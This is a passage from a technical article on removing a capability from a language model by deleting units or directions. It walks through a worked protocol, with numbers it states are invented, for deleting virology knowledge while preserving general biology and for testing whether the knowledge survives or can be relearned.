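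Groups of units are another exception. If fifty units hold copies of one capability and nothing else, compactness is very low, but deleting all fifty removes the capability. Conversely, each of the 64 hidden units that Shilov and colleagues designated in a layer might mix genetics with ecology. If those subjects had separate labels, the units would look badly mixed, but that wouldn't matter to someone who wants to delete all of biology.

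### Scores as inexpensive screening

Relearning tests take far too much compute to run on every unit. At 350 training steps per test, the number Shilov and colleagues needed, testing each of 4,096 units would take about 1.4 million steps, while testing twenty candidates would take 7,000. Scoring every unit takes only one pass through the labelled examples, because that pass records the activities of all the units.

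Some evidence suggests that selecting units by what they respond to helps. Farrell and colleagues also forced randomly chosen features to negative values. Some had no effect on the hazardous question, and others had large side effects. Only the biology-related features changed the answer with little other damage. When they changed several features at once, though, the side effects were similar to those of ordinary unlearning or worse.

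Screening by unit score can waste a test on a bad unit that scores high, but the more serious error is that a good candidate with a low score may never be tested. It therefore makes sense to add a few candidates chosen without unit scores, such as a direction from a supervised probe and the units with the largest estimated effect on the output.

### A protocol for two correlated capabilities

Suppose an engineer wants to remove virology from a language model and keep general biology. Most questions that require one also require the other. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure would be the same with real ones.

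**1. Define both capabilities by tasks.** The engineer writes 800 four-option questions of each kind:

- virology only ("Which family of viruses includes measles?")
- general biology only ("What does a ribosome do?")
- both ("Why does HIV need reverse transcriptase?")
- neither

The engineer uses half of the questions in each group to choose candidates and the other half for the final test. The questions vary in language and style. Before looking at any results, the engineer decides that the virology score must fall to 30% or less and that the general biology score may fall by at most 3 percentage points.

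**2. Screen.** On the first half, the engineer computes Dorrell and colleagues' CInfoM and minimality for every unit and compares both with the scores from shuffled labels. The equal groups make the two labels independent. The shortlist contains the best unit, a group of 60 high-scoring units and a direction from a probe. The engineer can score the direction by treating the activity along it as a unit.

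**3. Delete and test.** The second half of the questions gives these accuracies:

| Deleted | CInfoM | Virology only | Biology only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 80% | 80% | 76% | 85% |
| Best unit | 0.95 | 79% | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Group of 60 units | 0.70 | 30% | 62% | 29% | 84% |
| Direction | 0.90 | 29% | 79% | 30% | 85% |

The best unit has the highest score, but deleting it has almost no effect. Deleting the group removes the virology capability but also damages general biology. Deleting the direction removes the virology capability without damaging general biology. It also lowers accuracy on questions that require both virology and general biology, which is intended.

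Deleting random groups and directions of the same size shows how much damage any deletion does. With 400 questions per group and 4% of answers changing, the measured loss of 1 point in general biology has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the limit of 3 points is about as strict as this test allows. Recomputing a disentanglement score after deletion would not show what survived, because Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement can remain perfect when nine of ten factors are gone.

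**4. The engineer searches for damage and remnants.** To check for damage, the engineer generates harmless questions from virology keywords, as Ko and colleagues did, and adds tests of medicine and chemistry. To check for remnants, the engineer trains a new probe on the remaining activity, which tests whether the network can still recognize tasks that require virology. Prompts with hints and worked examples test whether it can still do those tasks.

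**5. Retraining.** The engineer writes the deletion into the weights so that nobody can simply switch it off. The engineer then fine-tunes copies of the edited model on virology, on general biology alone and on unrelated text, and does the same with a comparison model that has the same design but never trained on virology. If that is too expensive, a smaller pair of models gives a rough idea. If the edited model gets back to 80% accuracy after 5 million tokens of virology, but the comparison model needs 50 million to get there, most of what the edited model seemed to lose was probably still in its weights.

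**6. The decision depends on who can retrain the model.** With that result, the engineer shouldn't publish the weights as free of virology. The deletion may still be useful if the prompts in step 4 didn't bring the knowledge back and people can use the model only through a company's servers, without being able to fine-tune it. For a public release, it would be safer to train a new model, either without the virology data or with a removable part for virology, and then run the same tests on it.
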